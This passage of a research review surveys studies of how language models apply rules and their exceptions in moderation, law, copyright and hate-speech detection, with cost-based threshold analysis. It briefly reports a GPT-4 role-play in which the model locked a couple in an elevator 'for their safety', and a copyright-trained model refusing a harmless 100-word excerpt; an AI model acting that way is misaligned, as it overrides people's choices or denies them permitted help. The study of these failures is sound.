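GPT-4o learned more from 50 answers with explanations than from 303 without them. After training on the explained answers, it almost always bought the $10.01 flour, giving reasons such as "It's only a penny more". An explanation may help because it identifies the detail that decided the case, which a simple "yes" does not. But Gemini did slightly better without explanations, so not every model needs them. The GPT-4o figures cover fewer scenarios because OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets.

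The bottom row is the best evidence that the models learned something general, because in the two rows above it they were tested on the same cases they had trained on. To check whether training had only made the models say yes more often, the researchers also paired the models' refusal rates with people's rates for the wrong versions of each scenario, in every possible order. The correct order fit best.

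Part of the improvement may come from the temperature setting. The fine-tuned models ran at the default temperature, which varies their answers more and so makes them more like those of a divided group of people. But the models trained on yes-or-no answers were also much more lenient at temperature zero, with overall refusal rates of 54.2 percent for GPT-4o and 61.7 percent for Gemini.

Training a model to make exceptions in some situations can also lead it to make them where it shouldn't. For example, a company might train a model to be generous about damaged shirts and then find that it bends credit rules the company wanted to enforce exactly. Anyone who fine-tunes a model to make exceptions should also test it on rules that allow none.

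### The letter and the spirit of a rule

A restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A blind man comes in with a well-trained guide dog, which violates the rule's wording but not its purpose. Another customer brings a misbehaving monkey, which violates the purpose but not the wording. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) uses cases like these to test whether a rule's wording or its purpose has more influence on how people and models apply it.

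Researchers asked 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to rate on a seven-point scale whether someone had broken a rule. The rule's wording and its purpose both affected every model's ratings. To rule out memorization, the researchers wrote a second set of cases after the models' training data ended, and both still affected the ratings. People relied slightly less on the wording in the new cases, which the researchers had not expected, and so did all four models.

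The researchers then repeated the test with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3, varying the instructions and reversing the scale. The models' average ratings rose and fell with people's, with a median correlation of about 0.91, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

That correlation is weaker evidence about exceptions than it might seem. In half of the cases, the rule's wording and purpose led to the same answer, as when someone brings in an unruly dog, so models and people could easily agree. A model's ratings can also correlate closely with people's even if the model is consistently stricter. A related experiment used yes-or-no questions about cases like the guide dog, where someone had violated only the rule's wording. Claude 3 Opus answered that the rule was violated in 89 percent of these cases when the prompt mentioned a four-second time limit and in 98 percent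 when it mentioned 15 seconds of reflection. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 54 and 70 percent. Both models usually followed the wording, although the rule's purpose also influenced their answers.

The newest models in this research date from 2026. Nunes and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B at three levels of reasoning effort. The rule's wording and purpose both affected the judgments of all five models. Extra reasoning made no detectable difference for three models. For Claude Sonnet 5, the influence of the wording fell by about an eighth between low and high effort. The experiment did not measure how closely the models agreed with people.

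### Reading a rule broadly

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) found that language models tend to read rules broadly. Five open-weight models judged whether chatbot responses complied with each of 56 principles adapted from those Anthropic wrote for Claude, first without guidance and then with instructions to read the principle narrowly or broadly. When the narrow and broad readings led to opposite verdicts, the unguided verdict more often matched the broad one.

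Reading a rule's terms broadly can make enforcement harsher or more lenient, depending on whether the rule forbids or requires something. A narrow reading of a rule against harm might cover only physical injury, while a broad one also covers hurt feelings and damaged reputations. A model that read a hate speech policy broadly could remove more posts, including those that quote hate speech. If a rule requires a response to "support and encourage life", a broad reading could let more responses pass.

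He and colleagues also describe a dialogue in which GPT-4 played a robot that operated an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. During a virus lockdown, a couple asked to go to the lobby, and GPT-4 locked them in the elevator to keep them safe. A court could avoid such an outcome with the absurdity doctrine, which lets judges disregard or modify a provision when applying it would produce a result no reasonable person could endorse.

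The models often disagreed with one another too. For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one of the five models dissented in more than half of the conversations. The same policy can therefore lead to different decisions depending on which model a platform uses.

### Models as judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested whether GPT-4o is what legal scholars call a formalist, a judge who follows rules and precedents without regard to sympathy or the fairness of the result. They gave it a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment, and varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent influenced GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students had shown the same pattern, while the judges had shown the opposite one.

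Posner and Saran used prompts to try to make GPT-4o's rulings less formalist. According to Tech.co's *Study*, a news article about the experiment, they introduced the model to legal realism, the theory that factors outside the law also shape rulings. They urged it to think about justice more broadly and even told it to treat sympathetic defendants differently, but its rulings remained formalist.

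Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, whereas people balanced the two. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would decide.

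This suggests that the models' strictness depends partly on what they are asked. They can set a rule aside if the prompt makes fairness the test, but they have trouble weighing fairness against the rule. A developer who adds "be fair" to a strict policy may therefore get a model that ignores either the policy or the instruction to be fair.

Formalism has advantages. In a lecture in April 2026, Posner described an experiment in which human judges and AI models chose which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models, which the article does not name, made no mistakes. Posner still sees rigid consistency as a possible weakness, and asked the audience whether they would want law students as judges.

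### Breaking a rule and waiving it

These results conflict less than they first appear to, because the models had different decisions to make.

| Work | Question | Models |
|---|---|---|
| DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues | Will you act against this policy? | 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, none newer than 2025 |
| Nunes and colleagues | Did this person break the rule? | 13 models, from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 |
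| He and colleagues | Does this response comply with the principle? | Qwen 2.5 and 3, Llama 3.3, Gemma 2 and 3 |
| Posner and Saran | How should this appeal come out? | GPT-4o |
| Katz and Zamir | How should these disputes come out, by law or by justice? | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash |

Someone can agree with the models that the $10.01 flour breaks the friend's rule and still buy it. With the guide dog, a person may instead conclude that the rule was never meant to cover the case, so no exception is needed. GPT-4o, which was tested in both kinds of experiment, gave some weight to a rule's purpose when judging violations but was strict when it had to act.

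The rules also differed. A $10 limit leaves little room for interpretation, and several of the refusal scenarios concern hardship or near misses more than a rule's purpose. The torn shirt case is closer to the guide dog case, because a rule about original condition presumably exists to stop customers from returning clothes they damaged. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same models and people both questions about the same cases.

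Most contextual exceptions in copyright and moderation are part of the rule. If a hate speech policy allows quotation for the purpose of condemnation, a model that leaves such a post up is applying the policy. The letter-and-spirit experiments are therefore more relevant to a language-model judge with a complete policy prompt, while the refusal experiment shows the risk of an incomplete one. If the prompt only says to block clips longer than thirty seconds, a strict model will probably block the film review. The wording of an exception also affects whether the model applies it.

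None of these experiments shows that the human answer was right. Four in ten participants would have refused the delivery at 10.01 miles, and being in the minority does not make them wrong. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which compares people and models on questions of legal interpretation, also found that people disagreed with one another much more than the models did. It cites a study by Choi in which models were about as close to the average human answer as a typical person was. The three models' answers were 19.7 to 24.1 points from that average, and a typical person's were 21 to 23 points away.

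The legal experiments show the problem more clearly. If human judges set the standard, GPT-4o was wrong to ignore how likable a war crimes defendant was, and the models that chose the correct jurisdiction's law should have made more errors. Agreement with people is a reasonable goal when a model handles a shop's returns, but decisions about copyright exceptions are better judged against a reasoned decision by someone who knows the law and the facts.

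### Who has the authority to waive a rule

Even an agent that recognizes a bad result may have no right to prevent it. The friend's $10 limit concerns the friend's own money, but the food stamp threshold presumably comes from a legislature or an agency, so a counselor who approves a family at $151 is spending public funds without permission. The participants who approved the family did not have to answer to an auditor. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues note that professionals might follow policy more closely than laypeople, and accept that strictness may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many people.

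A model's leniency also has wider effects than a clerk's. A clerk who believes a false story about a torn shirt costs the company one refund, but a model may accept the same story from every customer who learns it. The experiment avoided this problem by stating as fact that the shirt arrived torn. A real agent often has only the customer's word, just as a platform often has only the uploader's word that a clip is licensed.

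Judges have the authority to use discretion, so Posner can reasonably worry about formalist ones. Appeals courts can also correct judges. Posner and his colleagues point out that the processes for training AI models on written principles have no comparable check. Like a clerk, a moderation model usually applies rules that somebody else wrote and remains responsible for.

But a clerk who cannot approve a refund can still ask a manager, so lacking the authority to waive a rule does not justify enforcing it in silence. In its consequentialist answer about the flour, GPT-4o similarly proposed leaving it on the shelf and telling the friend about the price. The friend could then have approved the extra cent. The experiment allowed only yes or no, so the researchers counted this answer as a refusal. Their refusal rates may include other answers that a manager would consider sensible.

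When an agent refers a case, someone has to answer, and the family without food stamps may wait up to 45 days in the meantime. Asking permission could take too long for the person who has fainted on the sidewalk. In such cases the rule's author has to decide in advance what the agent may do alone.

Referral also depends on the model detecting that a case is unusual. O1's answer about the shirt mentioned only the shirt's condition and the policy, so it gave no sign that the model had done this. Builders should therefore test separately whether a model detects a possible exception and whether it grants one. A model that is not allowed to overrule the studio's thirty-second limit could still report that the clip runs for forty seconds and that the critic appears to be analyzing it, then pass the review to a person who can decide.

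## How well language models recognize fair use, parody, quotation and reclaimed slurs

To apply an exception, a model has to recognize the cases it covers. Researchers have tested recent models on text that quotes hate speech to oppose it. Tests on reclaimed slurs mostly used older models, and there is very little evidence on copyright.

| Exception | Most recent model tested | Standard of comparison |
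|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slurs | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Majority votes of annotators |
| Hate quoted in order to oppose it | GPT-6 Sol | Labels built into the test cases |
| Parody | An evaluator from 2026 | Still needs checking by legal experts |
| Fair use | Apparently none | None |

### Agreement on reclaimed slurs

Google is retiring Perspective API, which many platforms have used to moderate comments. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight possible replacements on 300 English texts, each containing the n-word, the f-word (a slur against gay people) or the b-word. Four were general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. The other four were moderation systems: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. All eight are a generation or more behind current models.

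The question was whether each text used the slur in a reclaimed or a derogatory way. At least five members of the community that the slur targets had already labeled each text, and Chance and Chang took the majority vote as the correct answer. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

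A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative number means worse than chance. The annotators considered about 59 percent of the texts reclaimed. A model that called half the texts reclaimed at random would agree with them about 50 percent of the time. A model that called the same share reclaimed but agreed 65 percent of the time would have a kappa of (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.30. Across the three slurs combined, the best kappa was 0.30 and the worst was −0.10, which in this example would mean agreeing 45 percent of the time.

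Accuracy alone makes the systems look better than they were. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would be correct about 59 percent of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed text and nearly all the derogatory ones. Its developers built it mainly to catch harmful requests to chatbots, so this result doesn't show that it fails at that task. But a platform that used it to moderate posts would have removed every reclaimed use in the sample.

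The systems did best on the b-word, which people of all kinds now use casually. They did worst on the n-word, where the highest kappa was 0.04 and nearly all the others were negative. Chance and Chang conclude that these errors disproportionately affect Black users.

Part of that gap may come from the labels. The texts and annotations come from an earlier project, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* by Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), which found that the annotators barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that works for larger groups, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word, so people agreed least on the slur that the systems handled worst. Even an excellent model could not closely match a majority vote among people so divided. The texts were also unusually hard, because nearly half came from a collection that people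 wrote to fool hate speech classifiers.

### How a definition raised ShieldGemma's score

ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a text violates a written policy supplied with it. Its standard hate speech policy lists racial slurs as a violation. When Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is allowed, ShieldGemma's F1 score for identifying reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

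The improvement came largely from lowering the estimated probability of a violation for all texts. On average, the probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed texts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13, and for the b-word, the probability fell more for derogatory texts.

To see how this raises the score, suppose a system that can't tell reclaimed uses from derogatory ones checks 100 texts, 59 reclaimed and 41 derogatory.

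| Setting | Reclaimed texts left up | Derogatory texts left up | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 of 59 | 14 of 41 | 0.43 |
| Lenient | 40 of 59 | 28 of 41 | 0.63 |
| Allows everything | 59 of 59 | 41 of 41 | 0.74 |

The strict setting leaves up about a third of each kind of text, and the lenient setting leaves up about two-thirds. Changing from strict to lenient raises the system's F1 about as much as ShieldGemma's rose, although the system is no better at telling the kinds of text apart. Switching the system off would raise F1 even more, because all the text would stay up.

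ShieldGemma was somewhat more discerning than that, since the overall drop was larger for reclaimed texts than for derogatory ones. Most of that difference must have come from the f-word, given the results for the other two slurs. But a builder who looked only at F1 would overestimate how well ShieldGemma used the new sentence, and might not notice the additional abuse it let through. Separate error rates for reclaimed and derogatory texts would reveal both problems.

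Chance and Chang gave the general-purpose models a longer prompt that defined both kinds of use. With this prompt, Gemma 2 corrected more errors than it introduced for all three slurs, while Llama 3 and WildChat generally introduced more than they corrected. The models repeated the prompt's vocabulary whichever answer they gave. "Reclamatory", a word that appeared only in the longer prompt, became one of the most characteristic words in their explanations of why a text was *derogatory*. So an explanation that uses the policy's language is weak evidence that the model applied the policy.

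### Whether it helps to know who is speaking

The annotators were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group the slur targets. The basic prompt gave the models no information about the author, and only the longer prompt included that assumption. Some of the disagreement under the basic prompt may therefore have arisen because the models lacked this information.

Chance and colleagues asked annotators whether they would report each text as hate speech if its author belonged to the targeted group, and if the author did not. Specifying this did not make the annotators agree much more. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.18 when the author was a member and 0.15 when the author was not. Interviews with seven of the annotators suggested that they differed partly because of their own experiences with the words. The project had only 21 annotators, recruited through organizations for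 people working in AI, so other members of these communities might agree more or less.

*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, a competition in which 19 teams tried to identify reclaimed LGBTQ+ terms in 4,983 social media posts. Five native speakers had labeled each post. Teams could enter systems that read only the post and, for Italian and Spanish, systems that also read the author's actual biography.

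Adding the biography lowered the score in 15 of 24 comparisons, and the largest improvement was only about 0.03. Many biographies contained nothing useful, just phrases such as "Music lover" or the name of a city. This is good evidence against relying on biographies, but it doesn't show how a system would perform with reliable information about the author's relationship to the group.

In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) used a language model to judge whether each author's post and biography suggested membership in the LGBTQ+ community or solidarity with it, then trained their system on those judgments. It scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a simpler system that read the same text. The differences were too small to rule out chance. Guessing authors' identities therefore produced no measurable benefit to weigh against the privacy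 risk.

The best macro-F1 scores in the competition, which average the F1 scores for reclaimed and other uses, were about 0.90 in Italian, 0.78 in Spanish and 0.64 in English. A team using Claude 4.5 Haiku with a database of reclaimed terms won the English contest. A program that labeled nothing as reclaimed would have scored about 0.48 in English, so the winning system recognized some reclaimed uses, but not reliably enough to be trusted alone.

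The Italian scores may overstate how well software uses context. In the Italian test set, some words appeared only in reclaimed uses, while 451 of the 456 uses of "trans" were not reclaimed. A system could get many cases right by learning the usual answer for each word. Annotators also agreed more in Italian (alpha of 0.60) than in English (0.16).

### Hate quoted in order to oppose it

Counter-speech is easier to test than reclaimed slurs because someone who quotes a racist remark and calls it disgusting usually provides the necessary context in the same post. In 2021 Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a set of short, constructed texts that test 29 abilities, such as recognizing a threat, a negated insult or a quotation that condemns hate. According to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), Perspective API did better on HateCheck than the research models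 of the time but still had serious trouble with counter-speech and reclaimed slurs.

Newer models classify nearly all of HateCheck's texts correctly. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.976 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.974 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-6 Sol's score corresponds to about 75 mistakes in 3,728 texts. Even if all of them were wrongful flags, they would affect only about 6 percent of the 1,165 allowed texts. The overall score doesn't show whether the mistakes are concentrated in one exception, such as reclaimed slurs.

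HateCheck is also an easier test than a real platform. Its texts are short and clear, and because they have been public since 2021, newer models may have been trained on them. On comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, GPT-6 Sol scored only 0.68. That score is lower partly because the annotators used a different definition of hate speech and the models weren't given the surrounding conversations. But it still shows that a builder can't expect a model to do as well on real posts as on HateCheck. Tonneau and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5.1 had low precision on real tweets.

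Stating the exceptions in the prompt did not reliably help. Paschalides and colleagues gave models each dataset's own definition of hate speech, which for HateCheck explicitly allows counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. Across all the models and datasets, the definitions significantly improved agreement with the annotations in 29 percent of comparisons and reduced it in just as many. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) found that the choice of definition also affected three smaller models, but the effect varied by model and dataset.

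In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues audited moderation services that businesses can buy or use for free. They sent more than five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, including Perspective API. On a dataset of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, false positive rates ranged from 41 percent for OpenAI to 77 percent for Google's text moderation service. Words such as "gay" and "jews" often made the services more likely to label harmless sentences as hate speech.

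To find out why, the researchers read a sample of 928 false positives. Counter-speech accounted for 6 to 9 percent of these errors, depending on the service, and reclaimed slurs for 0 to 10 percent. Those percentages do not measure how often the services wrongly flagged counter-speech. If a dataset contains only a few examples, a service could flag all of them and they would still be a small share of its errors.

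The services also missed a lot of hate speech. On a collection of mostly machine-generated texts that avoid slurs, Perspective API flagged only 1.2 percent of the harmless texts but missed 75 percent of the hateful ones. Raising its threshold to protect counter-speech would have made it miss even more.

### Parody and the Deckmyn test

Parody requires a model to recognize a joke and then decide whether the law protects it. The main European case began when Johan Deckmyn, a Flemish nationalist politician, handed out a calendar based on the cover of a well-known comic. The original cover showed a benefactor scattering coins. In Deckmyn's version, the mayor of Ghent scattered the coins, while people of color and people wearing veils collected them.

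In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and must express humor or mockery. It doesn't have to be original in any other way or name its source. But a national court must fairly balance the parodist's freedom of expression against the rights holder's interests. The case concerned a drawing that evoked a comic, and the court held that the comic's owners had a legitimate interest in not being associated with the drawing if it conveyed a discriminatory message.

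Software can help compare a parody with the original work, which a match already identifies, but recognizing mockery takes more understanding. Striking a fair balance is a value judgment, so a program that recognizes every joke could still reach the wrong legal result.

In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) turned parts of EU copyright law into ten evaluators, together called PSALM. Some check for similarities in features such as plot and writing style. Others assess possible defenses, including parody (under the *Deckmyn* test), pastiche and quotation. Each evaluator breaks a legal concept into smaller questions, has a language model answer each one on a five-level scale, and combines the weighted answers into a score.

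This design lets a reviewer see which answer led to the result, so if the model missed the mockery, the reviewer can correct that answer without starting again. But choosing the weights requires another legal judgment, and courts don't publish numerical weights to copy. Splitting a question also doesn't guarantee a better answer. When Paschalides and colleagues divided hate speech definitions into separate questions, the results significantly improved in 20 percent of comparisons and got worse in about 37 percent.

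Scharrenberg and Sun used PSALM to examine text from Llama 3.2 models they had trained on translated historical Dutch literature. They did not aim to test whether it could settle disputes over people's parodies, and they write that legal experts still need to validate the link between its scores and findings of infringement. PSALM may be useful for organizing a review, but there is no basis yet for using its parody score to decide whether a video stays up.

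The pastiche evaluator follows criteria that an Advocate General, an adviser to the court, proposed before the court defined pastiche in its April 2026 judgment. Anyone using the evaluator would have to check that its questions still fit the law.

### Fair use and decided cases

No published study appears to have tested a current language model on a set of decided fair use cases. Research on fair use and language models has mostly been about whether the text that models produce infringes copyright. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023), for example, includes experiments showing that models can generate content that is not transformative.

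Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Nine Ways to Break Copyright Law and Why Our LLM Won't*. They collected 252 US rulings from the Copyright Office's Fair Use Index and recorded whether each court found fair use, rejected it or reached a mixed result. These rulings could be used to test how well a model predicts court decisions, but the researchers used them to train a model to answer users' requests lawfully. They then measured how well the model avoided copying while remaining useful.

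One of their examples shows how such training can make a model too cautious. A user asks for the first 100 words of a *Harry Potter* novel to study for school. The trained model declines on the grounds that verbatim excerpts "may not comply with fair use". But 100 words is a tiny part of a novel, and the 1976 classroom guidelines accepted prose excerpts of up to 1,000 words. Those guidelines were written for teachers and do not settle the student's case, but the student has at least a good argument for fair use.

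Past rulings are difficult to use as tests of whether a model recognizes fair use. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, the music publisher sued the rap group 2 Live Crew over a parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman". A trial court found fair use, an appeals court disagreed, and in 1994 the Supreme Court overturned the appeals court's ruling. Many articles and textbooks discuss the case, so a model that gives the Supreme Court's answer may be repeating its training data. The lower courts' rulings also show that experienced judges can disagree about whether the same song is fair use.

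Researchers could reduce the chance that a model has memorized the rulings by testing it only on those issued after its training ended, though there would be few of them. They could also change the names and some of the facts, but changing the facts might change the correct answer. Copyright lawyers would then have to judge the altered cases without knowing the model's verdict.

Court cases are also an unusual sample. People rarely spend years in court over an obvious copy or a clearly lawful quotation, so published rulings include a large share of difficult or valuable disputes. A model might do poorly on those and still handle most film reviews correctly. It might also do well on court cases and poorly in moderation, because a judge receives evidence and arguments from both sides, while a moderation model may receive only a clip and a caption.

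Past rulings can still provide a minimum standard. Statistical studies have found patterns in fair use decisions, so a simple formula could predict outcomes from a few facts, such as whether the use was commercial and how much it copied. To meet the standard, a language model would have to predict new cases more accurately than the formula. To compare the model with people, researchers could also ask several copyright lawyers to decide the same cases independently and measure how often they agree.

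### Missing facts and poor judgment

To find out why a model made a mistake, a developer can give a knowledgeable person exactly the same information. If the person can't decide either, the model probably lacked a fact. For example, a reply that consists only of a slur may be affectionate or abusive depending on the message before it, and better reasoning can't replace that message if the system left it out. The platform can supply the earlier message, but to learn whether a use is licensed, it would have to ask the uploader or the rights holder.

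A more capable model may make this problem harder to notice, because it could often infer correctly from someone's dialect or biography that they belong to a group. But group members who write in a less expected way would lose the exception, and an impostor could gain it by copying the right signals.

If a person can decide from the same information and the model can't, the model has made an error of judgment. Better models may fix these errors, and progress on HateCheck is the best evidence that they can. Its texts contain the information needed to classify them, and GPT-6 Sol classifies nearly all of them correctly. The eight systems' weak results on reclaimed slurs are little evidence of how GPT-6 Sol would perform if it were told who was speaking.

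Some disagreements remain even when everyone has the facts. The annotators who assumed that an author belonged to the group still disagreed about whether to report the post. There is no consensus for a model to learn in these cases, so whoever writes the policy has to decide whose view should prevail or leave the decision to the community where the post appears.

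## Choosing the action, the threshold and the cases a person must see

Suppose a language-model judge estimates a 70 percent chance that the film review breaks the rule and that no exception applies. The platform still has to choose whether to block the review, leave it up or have a person decide. That choice depends on the estimate and on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Deriving the threshold

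Let *p* be the probability that an upload is an unexcused violation, *W* the cost of a wrongful action and *M* the cost of a missed violation. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. Leaving the upload alone has an expected cost of *pM*. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*W* is less than *pM*, or

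*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If a platform considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a missed violation, then *W* is 4, *M* is 1 and the threshold is 0.8. The expected loss is 0.3 × 4, or 1.2, from removing the film review and 0.7 from leaving it up, so the platform leaves it up.

Someone has to set the two costs, and the parties will disagree about them. A studio would set *M* very high on the weekend a film opens. A platform loses very little from wrongful removals, so if it counted only its own losses, it would set *W* close to zero and remove almost everything. The platform should therefore include the harm to uploaders and audiences in *W*, even though it doesn't bear that harm itself.

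### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Suppose the platform can send a case to a reviewer who is always right, at a cost of 0.3 per case. Review is best when 0.3 is less than both *p* and 4(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is between 0.3 and 0.925.

| Probability of an unexcused violation | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Cost of asking a person | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.60 | 0.30 | Leave up |
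| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.30 | Ask |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.30 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Remove |

If review costs *c*, the platform should refer cases whose probability of violation is between *c*/*M* and 1 − *c*/*W*. When both kinds of mistake cost 1, this becomes Chow's 1970 rule, which refers cases between *c* and 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only needs to know which of the three ranges a case falls in, not its exact probability.

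The formula assumes that the platform can review every case in the range. If the team can read only 1,000 cases a day, it has to choose which ones to read. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) treats this as a different kind of decision with its own measures of success. The team should read the cases where a review prevents the most harm. If software would otherwise remove everything above 0.8, those are the cases near 0.8, where the software's decision is most likely to be harmful. If only people can remove posts, as in the triage simulation on Twitter, reviewers should start with the posts most likely to cause harm.

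The number of moderators needed can differ greatly by language. In that simulation, Tonneau and colleagues found that roughly 1,000 moderators could prevent most exposure to hateful tweets in German, while a similar result in Arabic would take at least ten times as many.

### When the reviewer can be wrong

A reviewer who makes mistakes is worth consulting less often. If reviewers wrongly clear 10 percent of violations and wrongly remove 10 percent of allowed uploads, the expected cost of a referral is

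0.3 + 0.1*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*).

The range of cases worth referring narrows as the error rate rises.

| Reviewer's error rate | Refer when *p* is between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 and 0.925 |
| 10% | 0.54 and 0.89 |
| 20% | 0.69 and 0.85 |
| 30% | 0.79 and 0.81 |

Above about 31 percent, the platform should stop referring cases and use the original threshold of 0.8.

The reviewer's average error rate is probably too low for this calculation, because the system refers the hard cases. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) had 1,854 Americans and six reasoning models choose which of two posts was more likely to violate a policy. The time people took and the number of tokens (small chunks of text) the models used varied similarly with difficulty. A platform should therefore measure its reviewers' errors on referred cases. It can also make those cases easier by giving reviewers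 facts the model lacked, such as the uploader's license.

### Checking that 80 percent means 80 percent

These formulas work only if the probabilities are calibrated. A judge is calibrated if about 80 percent of the cases it scores at 0.8 are unexcused violations, and likewise for every other score.

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 uploads at 0.95, and the system follows the formula and removes them all. If 95 percent are violations, the 50 wrongful removals produce a loss of 200, less than the loss of 300 from reviewing every upload. If only 70 percent are violations, the 300 wrongful removals produce a loss of 1,200, four times the loss from a full review.

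*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of systems that can decline to decide, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are only estimates, which in practice they always are. For example, Bluesky applies self-harm labels at a fixed cut-off of 0.96. If that score were a calibrated probability, the cut-off would imply that a wrongful label is 24 times as bad as a missed one. But the cut-off may just be a number that someone found to work reasonably well.

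Language models have no built-in score for policy violations, but an operator can make one from a yes-or-no answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Filter-And-Refine*, explain how TikTok does this. Before the model answers, it computes a raw score for each possible next token. If *y* is the raw score for "yes" and *n* is the raw score for "no", the final score is

*e*^*y* / (*e*^*y* + *e*^*n*).

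When *y* exceeds *n* by 2, the result is 0.88, but the model may be right only 70 percent of the time when it produces that apparent probability. The published accuracy measures don't show whether the scores are overconfident, because they depend on how well the model ranks videos, and halving every score would leave them unchanged. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0), penalizes overconfidence.

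To calibrate a judge, the operator has knowledgeable people decide a random sample of cases, groups the cases by score, and replaces each score with the share of its group that were violations. The operator should do this separately for each important exception, because a score of 0.9 might be right for plain reposts while only 60 percent of the parodies with that score are violations. The operator also has to recalibrate when the base rate changes, for example when a new film brings a wave of pirated copies.

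### What an imperfect judge adds to 10,000 matches

Suppose Content ID finds 10,000 correct matches, and an exception covers 1,000 of them. A system that removes every match makes 1,000 wrongful removals. A judge that recognizes 80 percent of the exceptions cuts that number to 200. If it also wrongly exempts 5 percent of the 9,000 violations, 450 of them stay up.

Using the same costs as before, and a reviewer who is always right, the platform has four options.

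| Approach | Wrongful removals | Violations left up | Cases a person reads | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every match | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Have a person read every match | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Follow the judge | 200 | 450 | 0 | 1,250 |
| Follow the judge's removals and have a person read what it excuses | 200 | 0 | 1,250 | 1,175 |

The last approach costs slightly less than following the judge alone. The judge allows 1,250 uploads, of which 450, or 36 percent, are violations, so they fall just inside the range for referral. Of the 8,750 uploads it marks for removal, 97.7 percent are violations, so having a person read them all would cost more than the mistakes it prevented. But the 200 people whose lawful uploads are removed then get no review unless they appeal.

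Rights holders could reasonably object to the 450 violations that the judge lets through. But following the judge also prevents 800 wrongful removals, so it is better than removing every match if one wrongful removal is more than about 0.56 times as bad as one missed violation. The result also depends on how common exceptions are. If an exception covered only 100 of the 10,000 matches, the judge would prevent 80 wrongful removals and let 495 violations through. Counting a wrongful removal as four times as bad as a missed violation, total harm would rise from 400 to 575. With that weighting and these error rates, the judge is worth using only if exceptions cover more than about 1.5 percent of matches.

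A platform might therefore use the judge for short clips with commentary, where exceptions are common, and skip it for complete films. The 80 and 5 percent rates are assumptions, so an operator would have to measure them on its own matches.

### Matching the action to the harm

So far this report has considered only removal. A platform can also take milder or harsher actions, and each has different downsides, so each needs its own threshold.

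| Action | What an innocent user may lose | How far the platform can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Some viewers and some reputation | Almost completely |
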